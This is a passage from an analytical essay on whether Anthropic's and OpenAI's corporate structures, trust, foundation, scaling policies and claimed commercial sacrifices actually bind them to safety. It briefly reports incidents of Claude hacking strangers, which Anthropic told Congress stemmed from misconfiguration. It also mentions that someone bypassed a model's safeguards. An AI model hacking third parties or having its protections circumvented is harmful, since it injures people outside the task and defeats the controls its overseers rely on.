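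Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they praised human control but sold much the same products. According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans. The criticism is convincing, but it also applies to Anthropic. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of a handover will add to the public backlash, so an executive can gain by defending human control in public. But building human control into a product makes it more expensive to use, because a customer whose AI has to wait for human approval must pay for reviewers, as the more cautious insurer did.

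Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a more specific proposal, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. OpenAI argued that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

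OpenAI's proposal recognises that alignment isn't enough, and a developer that followed it might have to give up its most powerful products. But the proposal is aimed at AI far more intelligent than people, whereas an employer will replace a worker with AI that does the job equally well for less money. OpenAI also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, while Kulveit and colleagues consider it one of the main forces displacing people. A limit that slowed gradual disempowerment would have to cover which decisions AI may make as well as how intelligent it is, and developers would lose sales of models they already have.

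## Do company structures and promises hold when safety costs money?

OpenAI has promised never to build superintelligence if doing so means giving up human control. Keeping that promise could cost its shareholders most of the value of their shares. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar promise in his November essay. He thinks people can build AI safely, but wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Both companies have unusual legal structures that would allow their leaders to keep these promises, but it is much less clear that anyone could force them to.

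### Permission to earn less

Directors of an ordinary American company can breach their legal duties by turning down too much money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that the directors would have had to accept even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider things besides the price.

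Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This permits directors to choose safety more than it requires them to. A decision satisfies Delaware law if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and didn't do something no sensible person would approve. The hypothetical fix from earlier would lose the developer $6 million but leave society $24 million better off. The directors could approve it without much fear of a lawsuit, and they could probably reject it just as safely.

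The people who would have benefited from the fix also can't sue over how the directors balanced the interests. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investors own $2 million of Anthropic, but few of them are likely to sue for a decision that would lower its earnings.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. Other AI shares were also falling, so we can't tell from the price whether investors discounted the stock for that status.

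### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has added two mechanisms of its own. The first is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* and planned for it to choose a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. The trust chooses directors through a single special share.

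The second device is a share held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything the trust doesn't decide. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the filing's warning that buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

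Much of Robert Armstrong's argument that investors will push out an executive who is too cautious doesn't apply to Anthropic under these rules, because its public shareholders can't push out anyone. They can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. But the founders' share would protect founders even if they were reckless.

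The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, and they would keep their votes after doing so. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4 percent of the company. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, a safety measure that lowered its value by 1 percent would cost each founder about $210 million now, and about $40 million after the gifts. The smaller loss should make it easier to choose safety, though a founder who wants to give as much as possible to charity still has a reason to care about the share price.

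### Could the trust stop the founders?

The trust's power is real but indirect. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They mainly choose directors and give advice. To stop a dangerous training run, they would probably have to find directors willing to stop it, or replace the ones who weren't.

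Even the right to choose most of the board may not give the trust control. In early October 2026 the trust was entitled to fill four of seven seats, but one of the four was empty, as the LessWrong user loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so his side would have won a vote that split along those lines. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

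Anthropic's investors could previously end the trust arrangement by a large enough majority, according to Fortune (2026). Under the new structure, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust with the support of the employees, who hold a separate class of shares that carry votes only on certain matters. He also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security analyst, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

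Anthropic has tried to plan for when its founders are gone. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But for now, Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. A listed company would normally have to fill that committee with independent members.

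About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company warns that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. Anthropic said less about what it would give up to prevent one. Mowshowitz thinks it played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

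### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still controlled it in November 2023, when the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without staff, and he was back within five days.

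OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, accepted the change on several conditions. Two of these conditions are that the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and that the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security.

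On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests, and two public officials have an interest in enforcing it. But the foundation received about 26 percent of a company then worth $500 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by 2 percent, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have given away. Anthropic's trust has no such financial conflict, because its share carries no right to money. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would largely have been supervising themselves.

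| Device | What it allows | Who can enforce or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors may put the mission ahead of profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, but outsiders can't |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees choose most of the board | The founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Anthropic's founder share | Founders can ignore other shareholders | The founders themselves |
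| OpenAI's foundation | It chooses the board and can halt a release | Two attorneys general can hold it to its agreements |

The attorneys general could also agree to weaken the conditions. One critic told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to do so because its structure was making it hard to go public at a good price.

### Untying the mast

Companies also make safety promises that no law requires. Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework published in 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, its wording "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. People compared the policy to the mast Ulysses had himself tied to so that he could hear the Sirens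 without steering towards them. One critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast".

The February 2026 revision removed that obligation. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training of more powerful models | No general duty to pause |
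| Do rivals matter? | No | Yes, because a delay depends on Anthropic's lead |
| Main check | Fixed requirements for each level of danger | Published risk reports and safety plans |

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would achieve little and that the change was needed for flexibility. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei cited flexibility in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance that the risks are under control.

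Calvin also criticises Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker than the main policy. He says it has no binding provisions about models used inside the company. If that framework is what counts under California's SB 53, the state can't do much when Anthropic relaxes the main policy.

Anthropic's board could revise the policy, and the trust had only an advisory role. The promise cost very little in 2023, when no model was close to triggering a pause. By February 2026 Anthropic was worth around $380 billion, and a pause might have cost it a large part of that. The potential loss probably contributed to the change in policy. But Anthropic had also learned by then that most of its rivals would not bind themselves in the same way and that governments would not soon require them to. A company that cared only about safety might have reconsidered too, although it would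 presumably have wanted to keep some fixed limit.

### A threshold for AI that speeds up research

Anthropic's revised policy still has thresholds, including one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches that threshold if it observes or expects such a speed-up. The company judges this itself, and a high estimate of the speed-up brings unwelcome attention.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration. (METR had questioned the methods behind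 Anthropic's risk reporting before, while agreeing that the risk was low.)

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

It is arguably impressive that Anthropic let METR in and that METR published an unflattering finding two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. An ordinary company would have tried to avoid that. But the August error was convenient for Anthropic, and it took an outsider to point it out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible safety precaution, but a company protecting its trade secrets would do the same, and readers of the report can't tell which motive mattered more.

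Reaching the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At the end of the month it announced the 14-day wait and the six-week training delay, perhaps partly in response.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had also helped lead InstructGPT. Their job was to find out how people could supervise AI much more capable than themselves, which is research that no customer pays for.

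The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company had 100 units in 2023 and tripled its supply each year, it would have 900 by 2025, and the promised 20 units would be about 2 percent of the total.

OpenAI apparently didn't provide even that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

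Nobody could enforce the pledge because it wasn't a contract, and OpenAI published no accounts that outsiders could use to check it. Breaking it did hurt the company somewhat, since Leike went to work for Anthropic, as the theory of a race to the top would predict. But OpenAI's business kept growing quickly, so the harm can't have been very large.

Good figures on safety spending are scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had about 16 people working on AGI safety, down from about 30. The company then had well over 1,000 employees. His count leaves out people doing more ordinary safety work, such as training models to refuse harmful requests. Any such figure depends on what counts as safety. The money spent on InstructGPT, for example, paid for both alignment and product development.

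For this reason, a company's total safety budget wouldn't be very informative. A figure for how much computing power goes to work that customers can't see, such as searching models for hidden goals, would be more useful. For a sense of scale, a fifth of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments would be $160 billion.

### What has Anthropic given up?

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he had named nine cases in a reply to Calvin on October 21. The table lists what Anthropic likely gave up in each case and a commercial reason that might also explain the decision.

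| Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kept Mythos-class models off general sale from February to June | Four months of wider sales and part of its lead | Avoiding a scandal or a ban, and gaining publicity |
| Adopted strict biological safeguards | Customers in biology | Avoiding blame for a disaster |
| Refused two military uses | A $200 million agreement, and possibly much more | Its reputation with recruits and consumers |
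| Turned away companies under Chinese control | Their business | Making Claude harder for Chinese rivals to copy |
| Supported export controls | Goodwill among chipmakers | Slowing Chinese rivals |
| Supported SB 53 | Political goodwill | Binding rivals to practices it already followed |
| Published *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Higher taxes, if governments agree | Reducing public anger |
| Published long reports on its models | Staff time, and material for critics | The trust of customers and recruits |
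| Put about 5 percent of its stock into a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at a value of $1.5 trillion | Public and political goodwill |

Anthropic limited its Mythos models to a small group of cyber defence partners until it had stronger safeguards. Amodei thinks the restriction probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that assessment is right, Anthropic kept its best model off general sale for about half the time a competitor took to nearly match it at this.

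The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in roughly $11.6 billion in the second quarter. At that rate, if selling Mythos widely would have added 10 percent to revenue, waiting four months cost about $1.5 billion. The loss could be much smaller if Anthropic didn't have enough computers to serve many more customers.

Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, suspected that the restricted release was partly caution and partly marketing. But Anthropic also had a better business reason than marketing to wait. Soon after it put Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails, on general sale in June, somebody bypassed the model's protections. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. This happened despite the stronger safeguards, so a release in February could have gone considerably worse.

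The biological safeguards are better evidence of sacrifice. Amodei says they are so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. A company interested only in profit would block obvious attempts to make a weapon, but it would be less likely to annoy so many legitimate customers to prevent a disaster, because the damage could far exceed what it could ever pay and others would bear the rest.

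Turning away Chinese-controlled companies also cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, according to a statement Amodei made during the Pentagon dispute. That was a lot for a company with revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, around the time it adopted the policy. But Anthropic also regards Chinese developers as competitors, so the policy isn't purely a sacrifice, and its support for export controls is even less of a sacrifice.

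The stock for the public benefit fund is by far the largest item, but it is a gift and doesn't by itself make any model safer. All the shareholders bear its cost. The shares carry no votes on most matters, so the fund won't have much influence over how Anthropic behaves.

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had substantial costs and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. His assessment seems about right. Amodei also chose the cases himself, to answer a critic who had just listed cases pointing the other way.

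Besides the policy changes, Calvin's nine-item list included deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. It also included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted part of this. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business, but agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, its draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

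That remark suggests a limit on how much Anthropic can give up. Amodei takes a more moderate view in his essay, where he allows that a race to the top can also work for a company that is behind. But if Anthropic believes that its influence depends on being at the frontier, it will regard any sacrifice that loses it that position as bad for the mission. It can then turn away some customers or wait four months, but it has an argument ready against anything larger. Of the nine decisions, only the Pentagon dispute may have seriously threatened its place among the leaders.

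### Should worried employees leave?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent but considered current models low-risk.

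*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson responded that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

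David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. It could cite the training pause that had just ended and the model it had just shelved, though these are little evidence about the culture Robinson described.

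On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A company that loses its most careful people loses skills it needs, and it can no longer point to them as proof that it is responsible. This could be expensive if enough people left together, but the company can usually replace those who leave one at a time, perhaps with people who worry less about safety. It also loses the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision or tell the public about one.

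At Anthropic this question is partly about votes, because the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust. If 30 percent of the staff opposed weakening the trust and half of them resigned, opponents would make up only about 18 percent of the remaining staff. But employees don't always use their power for caution. At OpenAI in 2023, they used it to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.
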